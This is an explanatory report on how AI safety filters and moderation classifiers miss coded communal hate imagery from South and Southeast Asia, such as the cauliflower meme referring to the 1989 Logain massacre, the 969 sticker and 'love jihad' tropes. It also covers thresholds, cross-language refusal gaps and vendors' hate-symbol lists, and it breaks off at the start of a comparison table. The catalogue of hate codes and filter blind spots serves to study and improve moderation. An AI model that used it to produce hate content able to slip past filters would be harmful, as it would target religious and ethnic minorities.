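# How well AI safety filters detect communal and ethnic hate imagery from South and Southeast Asia

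## How safety filters work and how a blind spot is measured

An AI safety filter is any part of an AI system or online platform that blocks, refuses or removes content judged harmful. Chatbots, image generators and social networks all use such filters, which commonly target hate against groups of people, among other harms. Most of the research and training data behind the filters is in English. Researchers have examined whether they also recognise hate against religious, ethnic and caste groups in South and Southeast Asia, using collections of text and memes, tests of image generators and studies of live platforms.

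In South Asian usage, "communal" describes relations, usually hostile, between religious, ethnic or caste communities. Communal hate is hostility towards people as members of such a community. *How Effectively Can BERT Models Interpret Context* (Khondoker, Taufik and colleagues, 2025), a study of Bengali social media comments, separates violence against religious groups from violence against ethnic ones. It also describes a picture that circulated in Bangladesh during the Hindu festival of Durga Puja in 2021, purportedly showing a Quran placed in a Hindu temple. In the violence that followed, at least 150 people were injured and attackers struck 80 temples. A viewer who knew nothing of the conflict would have had little reason to stop a picture of a book in a temple. Coded hate poses the same difficulty because its meaning rests on a word, object or scene that looks innocent to outsiders.

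### Four points at which a filter can act

When someone asks an image generator for a degrading picture of a religious minority, a classifier can screen the written request before any picture exists. The model that handles the request can also decline it, and a second classifier can inspect the finished picture. If the picture passes these checks and the user posts it, the platform has its own filters.

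In real products the first two points overlap. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes language-model checks that refuse some requests before they reach the image generator. A separate "safety reasoning model" then examines the text, any uploaded pictures and the finished picture. OpenAI tested the full system with requests written to elicit forbidden images. For hate, the main model produced a safe picture 87.7% of the time, the filters blocked 11.9%, and a violating image reached the user in 0.36% of cases. That last figure is low, but the card does not break it down by region or language. OpenAI also used automated labels to decide which pictures counted as safe, and it acknowledges that such labels may contain errors. If the filter and the labelling system both lacked the regional knowledge to recognise a coded hate image, the test would have counted that image as safe.

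Some request filters have no hate category. *InGuard* (2026) describes a small classifier that works on the numerical representation an image generator computes from the user's words. It scores three risks: pornography, gore and protected intellectual property. A request for a communal caricature would pass unless it also triggered one of these three.

The platform's filter matters because hateful pictures also come from unfiltered generators, photo editors and ordinary cameras. Platforms often buy or borrow a classifier and write rules that act on its scores, and these rules can fail even when the scores are good. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that some harmful posts on the social network Bluesky scored just under a fixed cut-off, while others scored near the maximum in categories that had no rule. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues,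 2025) lists age barriers, blocking by country, temporary holds and warning labels as alternatives to deletion, and describes systems that send borderline items to a human moderator.

Four filters give four chances to stop a picture, but the chances are not independent, because filters trained on similar data are likely to miss the same things.

### How a moderation classifier is built

A moderation classifier, also called a guard model or safeguard, scores text or an image against a list of harm categories. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI built one. The system is old, but OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still refers readers to the paper for the method.

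Building a safety filter starts with a harm taxonomy, a list of harm categories with definitions and examples. Markov and colleagues put threats and calls for violence in one class of hate and derogatory stereotypes in another. They treat neutral mentions of a group, or quoting hateful content in order to comment on it, as acceptable. Content that the definitions leave out has no category. OpenAI's 2026 guide names religion, ethnicity and caste under hate but applies the category only to text, so it doesn't cover a picture without words.

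Next, people label examples. An annotator who does not recognise a symbol will mark it harmless, and the classifier will learn to do the same. Even annotators from the region may not agree. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a safety test set for Southeast Asia, found that annotators disagreed more about cultural content than about generic topics. They disagreed, for example, about whether criticism of the Thai royal family was safe.

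Hateful examples are hard to find for labeling because they are rare. Only 0.17% of items in a random sample of OpenAI's traffic were hateful, so a batch of 2,000 would contain three or four. Markov and colleagues raised the share to 3.09% with active learning. They selected some items at random and others because the current classifier scored them high or close to 0.5, where it was least certain. But coded hate that the classifier confidently scores as harmless can enter the training set only through the random items, which contain almost no hate of any kind, so a blind spot can persist through many rounds of selection.

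Training then adjusts the model until its scores agree with the labels, and the model will use any shortcut the examples allow. An early version of OpenAI's classifier marked the bare phrase "black women" as hateful. In its training data, 17 of the 21 examples that contained "all immigrants" were hateful, enough for the model to treat the phrase itself as evidence of hate. The developers fixed some of this with 69,000 purpose-made examples after they noticed the fault. A fault in a language or symbol that nobody on the team tests will not be fixed this way. About 5% of the training set was non-English, and Markov and colleagues acknowledged that much of their data came from "a US-centric context".

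OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports that the new model outperformed the previous one in 98% of 40 languages tested, with a 5.6-fold gain in Bengali and a 6.4-fold gain in Telugu. These gains are relative to a weak starting point and do not measure how much hate the newer model still lets through.

The classifier gives each item a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks items that score above a chosen threshold. If the scores are well calibrated, about 70% of the items that score 0.7 break the policy. Calibration can differ greatly between languages. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran one multilingual toxicity classifier on harmless sentences in eleven languages and got a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore block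 the typical harmless sentence in Portuguese but not in French.

Research on general text classification, outside moderation, supports the same conclusion. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) used English items to set a threshold that would keep the error rate within 5% among cases the model decided itself. With the same threshold, the error rate exceeded 5% in 12 of 51 languages on one dataset and in all 15 on another. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends setting thresholds and reporting results separately for each language, since pooled figures hide the gap. This is sensible, but setting separate thresholds requires labelled data. With only about a hundred labels per language, the separate thresholds in *One Confidence Threshold* still exceeded the 5% limit nearly half the time on the first dataset.

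### What refusal training teaches, and in which language

A classifier is separate from the generator, and an operator can replace it or change its threshold. Refusal training changes the generator itself by teaching it to decline harmful requests. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) uses training items that each contain a harmful request, a preferred answer that refuses and a rejected answer that complies. Training makes the refusal more likely relative to the compliant answer. This method gives the operator no score and no threshold to adjust.

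Safety training in English can fail to carry over to other languages, but it does not always. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this with two Llama models whose refusal behaviour other developers had removed, retraining them on different mixes of languages. After English-only training, the larger model (70 billion parameters) gave harmful answers to 0.05% of harmful requests in English and to an average of 9.06% in six European languages with less training text, such as Slovenian and Latvian. Training on all twelve languages in the study cut the 9.06% to 0.77%, but the twelve-language set was also twelve times as large, which may account for part of the gain. In the same six languages, the smaller model (8 billion parameters) gave fewer harmful answers after English-only training (3.29%) than after training on all twelve languages (5.98%).

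Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked inside models for a mechanism. While a model processes a request, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Subtract the average state for safe English requests from the average for harmful ones and the result is a direction, r, which earlier research had tied to refusal. Oppong and colleagues made the same subtraction for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and calculated how much of the English direction reappeared:

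retained component = (r_English · r_other) ÷ (r_English · r_English) × 100

A value of 100 would mean that harmful requests in the other language push the state as far along the English direction as English ones do. In eleven of the twelve reported pairings of model and language, the value was below 10, and in several it was negative. The exception was Swahili in one Llama model, which reached 27. Each harmful request came both as a literal translation and as a version rewritten with local idiom and setting. The two versions produced almost the same direction, so most of the loss came from the change of language rather than the local detail.

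These experiments measured internal states in fairly small models, not actual refusals, and included no South or Southeast Asian languages. The same argument can be extended to symbols. Training ties refusal to features shared by the harmful requests in the training data, and a request for an ordinary object in a setting that gives it a hateful meaning may have none of those features.

### Miss rate, wrongful blocking and the regional gap

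A filter can err in two directions.

miss rate = hateful items let through ÷ all hateful items

wrongful blocking rate = harmless items stopped ÷ all harmless items

Statisticians know these as the false negative and false positive rates; Hartmann and colleagues call the two problems under-moderation and over-moderation. The regional gap compares miss rates for the same filter at the same threshold:

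regional gap = miss rate on regional hate − miss rate on comparable Western hate

Suppose a hypothetical filter catches 90 of 100 hateful Western images and 55 of 100 comparable regional ones. Its miss rates are 10% and 45%, so its regional gap is 35 percentage points. The table, in which all numbers are invented, also shows what might happen if the operator lowered the threshold.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
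|---|---|---|
| Hateful Western images caught, of 100 | 90 | 96 |
| Hateful regional images caught, of 100 | 55 | 75 |
| Harmless images wrongly blocked, of 100 | 5 | 15 |
| Regional gap | 35 points | 21 points |

Lowering the threshold can shrink the gap without making the filter any better at recognizing hate imagery from the region. At a threshold of zero, the filter would block every image and the gap would disappear, so the gap means little without the wrongful blocking rate.

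Real filters show the same trade-off. The classifier in *Iris Content Guard* (2026) caught 78.6% of harmful requests when its developers let it flag at most 5% of safe ones, and 88.6% when they allowed 10%. Default thresholds are often poor choices. Tasawong and colleagues found that two guard models balanced their errors best at a threshold near 0.1, well below the customary 0.5. Hartmann and colleagues tested Google's Perspective API in 2024 on a set of mostly slur-free English statements. It missed 75.4% of the hateful statements and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Yet it scored a randomly chosen hateful statement above a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time (an AUC of 0.83, where chance would give 0.5). Much of the failure was therefore due to the threshold, and a lower one would have caught some of the missed hate.

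### What a fair comparison needs

A high miss rate on regional hate shows that a filter is weak, but not that the region is the reason. On the general moderation benchmark *Safety-Flag* (2026), the guard model Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and another, ShieldGemma, missed 50.2%. If ShieldGemma missed half the hateful posts in a Hindi collection, that would be about the same as its miss rate on the general benchmark.

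A study can attribute misses to region only if it compares matched regional and Western material. Hartmann and colleagues point out that error rates for two groups are comparable only if the items are equally hard, because an even-handed filter will still make more errors on a set with more borderline cases. One of their remedies was to write neutral sentences and change only the name of the group. Symbols rarely have an exact Western counterpart, so researchers have to use judgement to match them on severity, explicitness and medium. Tasawong and colleagues pair each item in a Southeast Asian language with an English version. Since both versions carry the same content, the difference in results measures the effect of language, but measuring a regional gap requires a comparison with Western hate material.

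Sabadin and colleagues come close to fully demonstrating a blind spot, though theirs concerns language and was measured in text. They used about 140 hateful statements without slurs per language, together with harmless look-alikes such as replies that condemn hate. At a single threshold, the guard model PolyGuard missed 0.7% of the hate in English and 40.0% in Hindi written in Latin letters. A version of Qwen3Guard missed 8.6% and 77.1%. Neither model flagged harmless Hindi more often than harmless English, so caution in one language does not explain the difference. A new threshold would not fix it either, because both models had an AUC of 0.54 in Hindi, barely better than chance. Native speakers judged the same cases with 92% balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases). The toxicity classifier missed more hate in English (42.1%) than in Hindi (18.6%),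 but it also flagged 57.7% of the harmless Hindi cases. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard were designed to judge requests to chatbots, which is a different task from moderating hate speech.

Chance alone can also produce gaps between languages. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a filter's true miss rate were 10% in every language, a comparison of ten languages with 100 cases each would still show an average difference of 9.2 points between the best and worst. They estimate that reliably detecting a 10-point shortfall takes about 200 cases per language, and a 5-point shortfall about 800. Chance is unlikely to explain the invented 35-point gap, even with 100 images a side, because its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 24 to 46 points. A five-point gap on the same images could easily be due to chance.

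To show a regional blind spot, a study has to test one filter, at one stated threshold, on regional and Western hate of similar severity and explicitness in the same medium. People who know the conflict need to decide which items are hateful, and the results need to include how often the filter wrongly blocks harmless regional look-alikes. A study that tests only regional material can still show that hate gets through, which is what matters most to the people targeted, but it can't show whether the filter detects Western hate imagery, such as swastikas, any better.

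## How hate is coded in South and Southeast Asian communal conflicts

Most of the communal hate that monitors collect in the region does not openly call for violence. In *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), Human Rights Myanmar analysed 232 Facebook posts that it judged serious enough to restrict under international human rights law. Three-quarters contained slurs or mockery of a group's identity, and 61% accused a whole group of being criminals, terrorists or a security threat. Fabricated events or quotations appeared in 22%, and comparisons with animals, disease or filth in 14%. Almost two-thirds combined several of these forms. Only 1% called for imminent physical harm, but the monitors had left out the most dangerous posts, which they reported to Facebook as soon as they found them. The posts came from keyword searches, recommendations and referrals, so the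 percentages may not represent hate on Facebook as a whole.

More than half of the Facebook posts targeted the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from western Myanmar. On Telegram and TikTok, the same monitors found more hostility towards women and towards the Rakhine and the Chin, two other ethnic minorities.

### Slurs and ordinary words

Some words are used mainly as insults. In Bangladesh, for example, one slur for Hindus comes from Arabic and means "accursed". A word list can catch a slur like this, at least in its usual spelling.

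Many other insults are also the ordinary or official name of a group. Indian government records use the caste names of Dalits, the castes that others once treated as untouchable, and people also use these names as abuse. In *Swaran Singh v. State* (2008), India's Supreme Court ruled that calling a Dalit man by his caste name in public view, with intent to humiliate him, is a crime. The court relied on the word's current popular meaning, not its origin in a trade. In Pakistan, people insult Christians with the name of a sweeper caste to which many of their ancestors belonged.

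"Qadiani" is even harder to filter. Ahmadis, who belong to a religious movement founded in Punjab in the nineteenth century, consider the word derogatory, but Pakistan's constitution uses it in the clause that declares them non-Muslim. A filter that blocked the word everywhere would also block quotations of that clause and much of the reporting on the persecution of Ahmadis.

A government can also change a word's status by decree, and people may disagree about whether a word is a slur. In 1967 Indonesia's government made "Cina" the official term for ethnic Chinese people, many of whom found it insulting. President Yudhoyono revoked the order in 2014 and restored "Tionghoa". Many Cambodians defend "yuon" as the ordinary Khmer word for Vietnamese people, but many Vietnamese consider it a slur. The Burmese word "kalar", which Facebook once banned, can likewise be a neutral term or a slur.

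A neutral word can be hateful when applied to certain people. "Bengali" is a normal name for an ethnic group, but in Myanmar, calling the Rohingya "Bengali" is a way of calling them foreigners. Amnesty International cites a Facebook post that did this and called the Rohingya dogs in the same sentence. India Hate Lab's *Hate Speech Events in India 2025* (2026) recorded 1,318 public events with hateful speeches, and in 192 speeches the speaker called Bengali Muslims "Bangladeshi infiltrators".

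### Emblems, numbers and animals

Numbers that look harmless can carry communal hate. In Myanmar, "969" stands for the attributes of the Buddha, his teachings and the monastic order. It is also the name of a movement that *Hate Speech Ignited* (Burma Monitor and Progressive Voice, 2020) lists among the country's ultranationalist groups. Supporters put 969 stickers on Buddhist-owned shops and urged people to boycott Muslim ones. Muslims in the region had long marked halal businesses with 786, which stands for the opening words of the Quran. Propagandists added its digits to get 21 and presented the total as proof of a Muslim plan to take over the country in the twenty-first century. A round sticker with three digits on a shop door gives a filter very little information about its meaning. The swastika poses a related problem because it is a religious sign for Hindus, Buddhists and Jains as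 well as a Nazi one.

Some emblems come from other countries. Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character adopted by the American far right, appears in Hindu nationalist memes in saffron, a colour associated with Hinduism. A filter trained on Western examples of Pepe may well recognise the frog but miss whom the meme targets.

Animal comparisons should be easier to detect, because people everywhere dehumanise their enemies this way. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate found images of snakes wearing skullcaps among 1,326 AI-generated anti-Muslim posts (*AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India*, 2025). A filter has to recognise the snake as an insult and the skullcap as a sign of who is being insulted, then connect the two. Similar comparisons appear in speeches. India Hate Lab counted 141 that described minorities as "termites", "parasites", "pigs" or the like.

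Some hateful images show animals as victims. Scroll, an Indian news site, describes an AI-generated picture of a man in a skullcap wielding a knife under the sign "Abdul beef shop" while cows weep outside. Many Hindus hold cows sacred, and rumours about beef have set off attacks on Muslims. A viewer who doesn't know this could mistake the picture for an advertisement for vegetarianism.

### Conspiracy tropes

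A trope is a stock story or image about a group that people repeat until a single detail is enough to bring it to mind. One of the most common in India is "love jihad", the claim that Muslim men court Hindu women to convert them. In December 2017 Shambhu Lal Raigar killed a Muslim man, posted a video of the killing and cited "love jihad" as his justification. In Myanmar, Burma Monitor and Progressive Voice describe a similar story, in which Muslim men prey on Buddhist women to convert them and their children. Some Muslims in India make the reverse accusation, that Hindu men seduce Muslim women away from Islam, and call it the "Bhagwa Love Trap" ("bhagwa" means saffron), according to the Indian fact-checking site Alt News in *Cryptic cauliflower memes referring to mass killings in 1989 Bhagalpur riots resurface*.

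A picture of a couple can be enough to convey the "love jihad" story to people who already know it, but most pictures of interfaith couples are harmless. In 2020 the Indian jeweller Tanishq withdrew an advertisement that showed a Muslim family celebrating with a pregnant Hindu daughter-in-law, after critics accused it of promoting "love jihad". A crude filter for "love jihad" imagery could block the same advertisement.

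"Rail jihad" is the accusation that Muslims sabotage railways to cause crashes. In September 2024, the Indian outlet BOOM found AI-generated pictures of visibly Muslim men placing rocks on railway tracks. The volume of AI-generated hate in the Center's collection also spiked that month. "Land jihad", "vote jihad" and "thook jihad" (about spitting in food) are similar accusations, and almost half of the speeches that India Hate Lab recorded in 2025 invoked a theory of this kind. Speakers can easily create new versions by putting another noun in front of "jihad".

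In February 2018, a customer at a Muslim-run restaurant in Ampara, Sri Lanka, accused the staff of putting sterilisation pills in the food of Sinhalese diners, who are mostly Buddhist. A mob attacked the restaurant and a mosque. Government analysts later found only lumps of flour. A photograph of a plate of curry could convey this accusation without showing anything identifiably hateful.

The usual accusation against Christians in India is that they convert Hindus through bribery or deceit. India Hate Lab counted 162 events targeting Christians in 2025, up from 115 in 2024.

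### The cauliflower

An allusion to a massacre may be even briefer than a trope. Alt News reports that Hindu nationalists use the single word "Godhra" as a veiled threat. Godhra is the town in Gujarat where a train fire killed Hindu pilgrims in 2002, followed by riots in which more than 1,000 people died, most of them Muslims. A filter can look up a place name, but the cauliflower, another such allusion, gives it less information.

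In October 1989, false rumours that Muslims had murdered Hindu students set off about two months of violence around the city of Bhagalpur, in the eastern Indian state of Bihar. Estimates of the dead, most of them Muslims, range from over 900 to well over 1,000. On 27 October, a mob killed 116 Muslims in the village of Logain, by the most common count, though SabrangIndia's *What the 'Cauliflower' in BJP Karnataka's X Post Means* (2025) gives 110. The killers buried the bodies and planted cauliflower saplings over them. On 21 November, according to Alt News, an official on a relief mission overheard villagers talking about the plants and uncovered the massacre. In 2007, a court convicted 14 people, including the police officer who had led the mob.

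*The Dangerous Rise of India's 'Cauliflower' Meme* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2025) traces the earliest known version of the meme to an anonymous post from about 2021. Its first users were "trads", a subculture of hard-line Hindu nationalists who consider Prime Minister Narendra Modi too moderate. They began to call themselves "cauliflower farmers". SabrangIndia reports that some early versions were barely disguised and showed women in hijab as cauliflowers.

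The meme tends to return after communal violence. On 18 March 2025, a day after deadly clashes in the city of Nagpur, an account on X posted a picture of a woman tending a field of cauliflowers, captioned as a solution to the violence. Another user recalled an excellent crop in 1989 and added "IYKYK" ("if you know, you know"). Many people reported the second post, and X suspended the account.

Politicians then began using the cauliflower image. On 23 May 2025 the Karnataka branch of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), India's Hindu nationalist governing party, posted an AI-generated picture of Home Minister Amit Shah holding a cauliflower over a gravestone that reads "RIP Naxalism". Naxalites are Maoist insurgents, and police had just killed one of their leaders. On 14 November 2025 Ashok Singhal, a BJP minister in the state of Assam, posted a photograph of a cauliflower field with the words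 "Bihar approves Gobi farming" ("gobi" is Hindi for cauliflower). Votes in the Bihar state election were still being counted and the BJP's alliance was ahead, Scroll reported in *Assam minister's 'cauliflower farming' post during Bihar vote count triggers row*. The opposition politician Gaurav Gogoi called the post "vulgar and shameful", but the minister did not delete or change it, according to NDTV.

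The table sets out what three kinds of viewer would probably make of the two posts.

| Viewer | Singhal's post | BJP Karnataka's post |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector | A field, green and white vegetables | A man, a cauliflower, a gravestone |
| Text reader | Voters in Bihar support growing cauliflowers | An insurgency is over |
| Informed local person | An election victory presented as approval for the Logain massacre | A joke about dead Maoists that borrows the mass grave at Logain |

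Combining the object detector's findings with the text reader's would not help much with Singhal's post, because the picture and the caption are both about farming. In the Karnataka picture, the gravestone at least signals death, but the writing on it refers to an armed movement rather than a religious group. Alt News, in *After Maoist deaths, BJP Karnataka shares cauliflower meme*, thought an unsuspecting viewer might find the picture odd but harmless.

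The training data of a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together, may include news reports about Logain. The model would still have to connect those reports with a picture of vegetables, using only the words "Bihar" and "gobi" in Singhal's post.

The local interpretation is also uncertain. SabrangIndia treats the cauliflower as a coded call for genocide against Muslims, but the Karnataka post was about Maoists. By then the symbol was becoming a general joke about killing enemies. An annotator could reasonably label that post as glorifying a massacre but be unsure which group, if any, it attacks.

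### Fear speech

Many of the tropes above contain no insult. Researchers call this fear speech. *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (Saha, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) follows the legal scholar Antoine Buyse in defining it as expression "aimed at instilling (existential) fear" of an ethnic or religious group. Kiran Garimella told BOOM that the railway pictures and others like them were clear examples. The pictures show Muslims doing something terrible and leave viewers to conclude, without being told, that Muslims are bad.

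The 2021 study collected messages from more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about Indian politics between August 2018 and August 2019, a period that included a national election. Annotators read about 27,000 posts that mentioned Muslims and marked 7,845 of them as fear speech. The researchers then tested two existing tools on the collection. An India-specific list of hateful words reached a macro F1 score of 0.53, and a hate speech model reached 0.49. F1 combines the share of relevant posts a tool finds with the share of its finds that are correct, and macro F1 averages this over the classes. Labeling the same mix of posts by coin toss would score about 0.48. Because the word list was specific to India, a lack of regional vocabulary can't fully explain its low score. The list was designed to detect abuse, and most of the posts contained none.

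The same group followed this with a much larger study, *On the rise of fear speech in online social media* (2023). It used posts from Gab, a lightly moderated American network popular with the far right. Annotators labelled about 10,000 posts, marking some 1,800 as fear speech and 4,000 as hate speech. A classifier trained on these labels then identified about 400,000 fear speech posts and 700,000 hate speech posts in a larger collection.

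Google's Perspective API gave the annotated hate speech an average toxicity score of 0.69, compared with 0.51 for fear speech and 0.47 for normal posts. Because the averages for fear speech and normal posts are so close, a threshold low enough to catch most fear speech would probably also flag many normal posts.

Fear speech also spread further. Saha and colleagues compared the 479 users who posted the most fear speech with the 483 who posted the most hate speech, and found that the fear group had more followers and were more central in the network. They also looked at 179 active users who posted neither kind but followed people from both groups. Fear speech made up 1.5% of the posts these users received and hate speech 2%, yet they reposted fear speech almost four times as often. Separately, paid judges compared 100 pairs of posts and found the fear speech more believable in 69.

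There are reasons to be cautious about the numbers. The annotators agreed only weakly (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the large counts include the classifier's mistakes. People who post fear speech may also differ from people who post insults in other ways that gain them followers. The researchers also ran their classifier on 4.1 million tweets and found about 400,000 fear speech posts and 31,000 hateful ones. They took this as a sign that Twitter removes open hate but leaves fear speech up. But they had selected those tweets using keywords from fear speech topics, so more fear speech was to be expected.

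None of the Gab data is South Asian, and neither study tested a filter on images. But the WhatsApp study suggests that the pattern holds in India, where fear speech also spread faster than other messages. Hari Prasad, who wrote the Center's article on the cauliflower, reports a related comparison of memes from 2021. Memes from neo-Nazis and from supporters of the American gunman Kyle Rittenhouse mostly celebrated or called for violence, while Hindu nationalist memes more often presented Muslims as a threat to the survival of Hindus. If this difference holds generally, a filter tuned to violent Western memes would be poorly suited to much of the Indian material.

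Armies use fear speech too. For *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), the United Nations' Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar examined 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017, when the military drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya out of the country. It found thousands of hateful posts portraying the Rohingya as a threat to Buddhism and Myanmar's other ethnic groups, and traced all 43 pages to a single network tied to the military.

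Training data for this kind of content is still patchy. *From Emotion to Expression* (2026), a survey of datasets about fear, found that most come from computer science and few reflect the social sciences, where researchers developed much of the theory of group threat.

### Why fixed lists go stale

The simplest way to give a filter regional knowledge is a list of hateful terms and symbols, but such lists go out of date quickly. PeaceTech Lab, an American organisation that compiles hate speech lexicons, describes its *Hateful Speech and Conflict in the Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2021) as a "snapshot" of how contributors understood the terms over seven months of 2020, and warns that meanings may have changed since. The same warning could apply equally to lists for South and Southeast Asia.

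Even when a word stays the same, its spelling can vary. Hindi has no single standard spelling in Latin letters, so "gobi" is also written "gobhi", and people can invent further variants to avoid a filter. The WhatsApp collection contained more than a dozen languages, and a single message could mix several. A list of Hindi terms will miss any hostility in the English half of a mixed sentence.

For years, many phones in Myanmar used a font system called Zawgyi for Burmese text, while others used the international standard, Unicode. The two can store the same visible word as different sequences of characters, so a search for one version may not find the other. Burma Monitor and Progressive Voice name this mismatch among the main obstacles to detecting hate on Facebook in Myanmar.

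Software can help extend a list of terms. Saha and colleagues started with a few words for Muslims. For each word, a program suggested 30 terms that appeared in similar contexts. The researchers picked the relevant ones by hand and repeated the process until they found nothing new. The method found terms for the targeted group, but it considered only expressions that occurred at least 15 times, so it would miss new codes that were still rare. It also works only on text, so it could not find coded images, such as a photograph of a vegetable.

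Users also change codes faster than anyone updates lists. References to Logain have included "cauliflower farming", "organic farmer", fertiliser and a good harvest in 1989, and each new phrase needs a new entry. Saha and colleagues found that hashtags that began in normal posts on Gab reached fear speech after about 83 days and hate speech after about 124. Borrowed hashtags put hostile posts in front of ordinary readers, and a filter must either ignore the hashtag or block everyone who uses it.

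### When the symbol is innocent

A filter that blocks pictures of cauliflowers would mostly block harmless images, because nearly all of them simply show the vegetable. An Instagram search for "cauliflower farming" returns real agricultural posts alongside coded hateful ones. The same problem applies to almost every symbol in this section, from snakes and skullcaps to the number 969.

These symbols also have innocent uses, which is a decisive objection to blocking them on sight, but context can help tell the uses apart. The Rabat Plan of Action, a United Nations framework for judging incitement, lists six factors: the social and political context, the speaker's position, intent, content and form, reach, and the likelihood of harm. In the Nagpur case, most of these factors support reading the image as incitement. The account posted a picture of a cauliflower field a day after a riot and called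 it a solution to the violence. Its profile contained the words "Cauliflower Farmer" and the initials of "Bhagwa Love Trap", and it had a record of inflammatory posts about Muslims. A seed merchant's post of the same field would lack this context.

Fear speech is harder to classify, because a true report of a crime can look just like an invented one. The judgment depends on whether the event happened, which a filter can't determine from the image, and on whether the post blames one person or a whole community. Saha and colleagues doubt that platforms can simply ban fear speech and suggest answering it with counter-arguments and fact-checks instead.

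Journalists and human rights groups also reproduce hateful symbols to explain them, as Alt News did with the cauliflower posts. Who posted the image and the text around it usually make the purpose clear, but a filter that looks only at the picture would treat the explanation and the threat alike.

A platform can check the account behind a post, along with the caption, date and replies. An image generator asked for a field of cauliflowers usually has none of this information, and refusing would achieve little because stock photo libraries offer the same picture. But if a request combines a named politician, a cauliflower and a gravestone, the combination itself is a clue for a filter that can link cauliflowers to Logain.

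## What filter makers say their systems look for

A filter can link cauliflowers to Logain only if its maker supplied the link or the model learned it in training. Makers publish part of what they supply in developer guides, label lists and model reports. OpenAI, Microsoft, Hive, Amazon, Google and Meta all describe their image filters in enough detail to compare. Any hate symbols they name are Nazi emblems, the flag of the slaveholding American Confederacy, the insignia of the Ku Klux Klan (an American white supremacist group) or the flags of the jihadist groups ISIS and al-Qaeda. None of the six names a symbol from a communal conflict in South or Southeast Asia.

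### Which filters look for hate in pictures

OpenAI's moderation guide lists 13 categories of harm, only six of which apply to images. Hate is among the seven marked "Text only". If a developer sends a picture without text, the hate score is 0, even for a Nazi flag. The filter therefore has no regional gap on such pictures, because it misses hate imagery from every region.

A developer could mistake this 0 for a confident finding that the picture is harmless, although each response includes a field that shows which kinds of input a score covers. The words on a meme are part of the picture, so the developer would have to extract them and submit them as text. Some hateful pictures may also set off another category, such as violence. OpenAI's own example, a frame from a war film, scores above 0.8 for violence. A picture of a mob burning a mosque might also score high, but one of a snake in a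 skullcap probably wouldn't.

Microsoft's Azure cloud service puts filters around the OpenAI models it hosts and grades each picture for hate as safe, low, medium or high. Microsoft lists Nazi, Confederate and Klan symbolism under low, or under high if the picture glorifies it. It lists Nazi and Confederate flags and merchandise under medium.

Microsoft's filter blocks hate rated medium or higher by default, but Microsoft lists "stereotyping" under low. An AI-generated picture of Muslim men placing rocks on a railway track could therefore be rated low as a stereotype and get through. A reviewer could also defend rating it medium, because that level includes imagery that promotes avoidance of a group.

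Microsoft's grading of text is clearer about fear speech. Its guide to the related Content Safety service, updated in November 2025, gives an example for each level on a scale from 0 to 7. The example for level 3 accuses a whole group of being aggressive and of repeatedly attacking "us" for no reason. This is close to a textbook case of fear speech, but Microsoft counts level 3 as low severity. The default setting would let it through, although customers can choose a stricter one.

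The American company Hive takes a narrower approach. Its *Visual Moderation* describes separate yes-or-no classifiers for Nazi symbols, Klan symbols, the Confederate flag, and the flags of terrorist organisations such as ISIS and al-Qaeda. The classifiers detect these emblems whether or not the image is hostile, so a clearly identifiable Nazi uniform counts even in a museum. A photograph of Klan leaders in ordinary clothes does not count, nor does a picture containing the word "Nazi" but no Nazi symbol. A hateful picture with none of the listed emblems falls outside all four classes.

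In 2020, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, added a "Hate Symbols" category to its image filter, Rekognition, with three labels: "Nazi Party", "White Supremacy" and "Extremist" (*Amazon Rekognition adds support for six new content moderation categories*, 2020). AWS (2024) then released a new version with 26 more labels, a third level of detail and the ability to recognise drawings and animation. *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response*, AWS's guide to converting old labels into new ones, shows that the three hate labels kept their names and were not divided further, while nudity now has separate labels for different parts of the body. "Extremist" could include regional emblems, but it is impossible to tell from the name alone. For anything more specific, AWS suggests that customers train a model on their own examples.

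Google's image filter has no default policy on hate. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), by the company's ShieldGemma Team, describes an image classifier that anyone can download, with default policies on sexually explicit content, violence and gore, and dangerous content such as instructions for making weapons. One of the team's tests used UnsafeBench, a public collection with eleven categories of unsafe images, including hate. The team kept only the images closest to its own three policies, which excluded the hate category.

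Customers can write their own policy for ShieldGemma 2, although the team did not specifically train it for policies other than its own. Under the training instructions, the model's decision "should not include any interpretation outside of the safety policy". A filter given a policy against "hateful images" might therefore catch little coded hate unless the customer also explained what a cauliflower field or a 969 sticker can mean. The team also excluded pictures that become harmful only through text laid over them, which is how many memes work.

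Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still presented Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest safeguard model in March 2026. The model has a hate category, but Meta designed it to judge pictures only together with the text of a chatbot request. It does not support AI-generated pictures, which excludes the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's entire collection of AI-generated anti-Muslim posts.

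The table compares these systems with OpenAI's image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.5. For undated documents it gives a month when the document was online.

| System | Date of document | Hate category for images | Hate symbols named | Languages trained or tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
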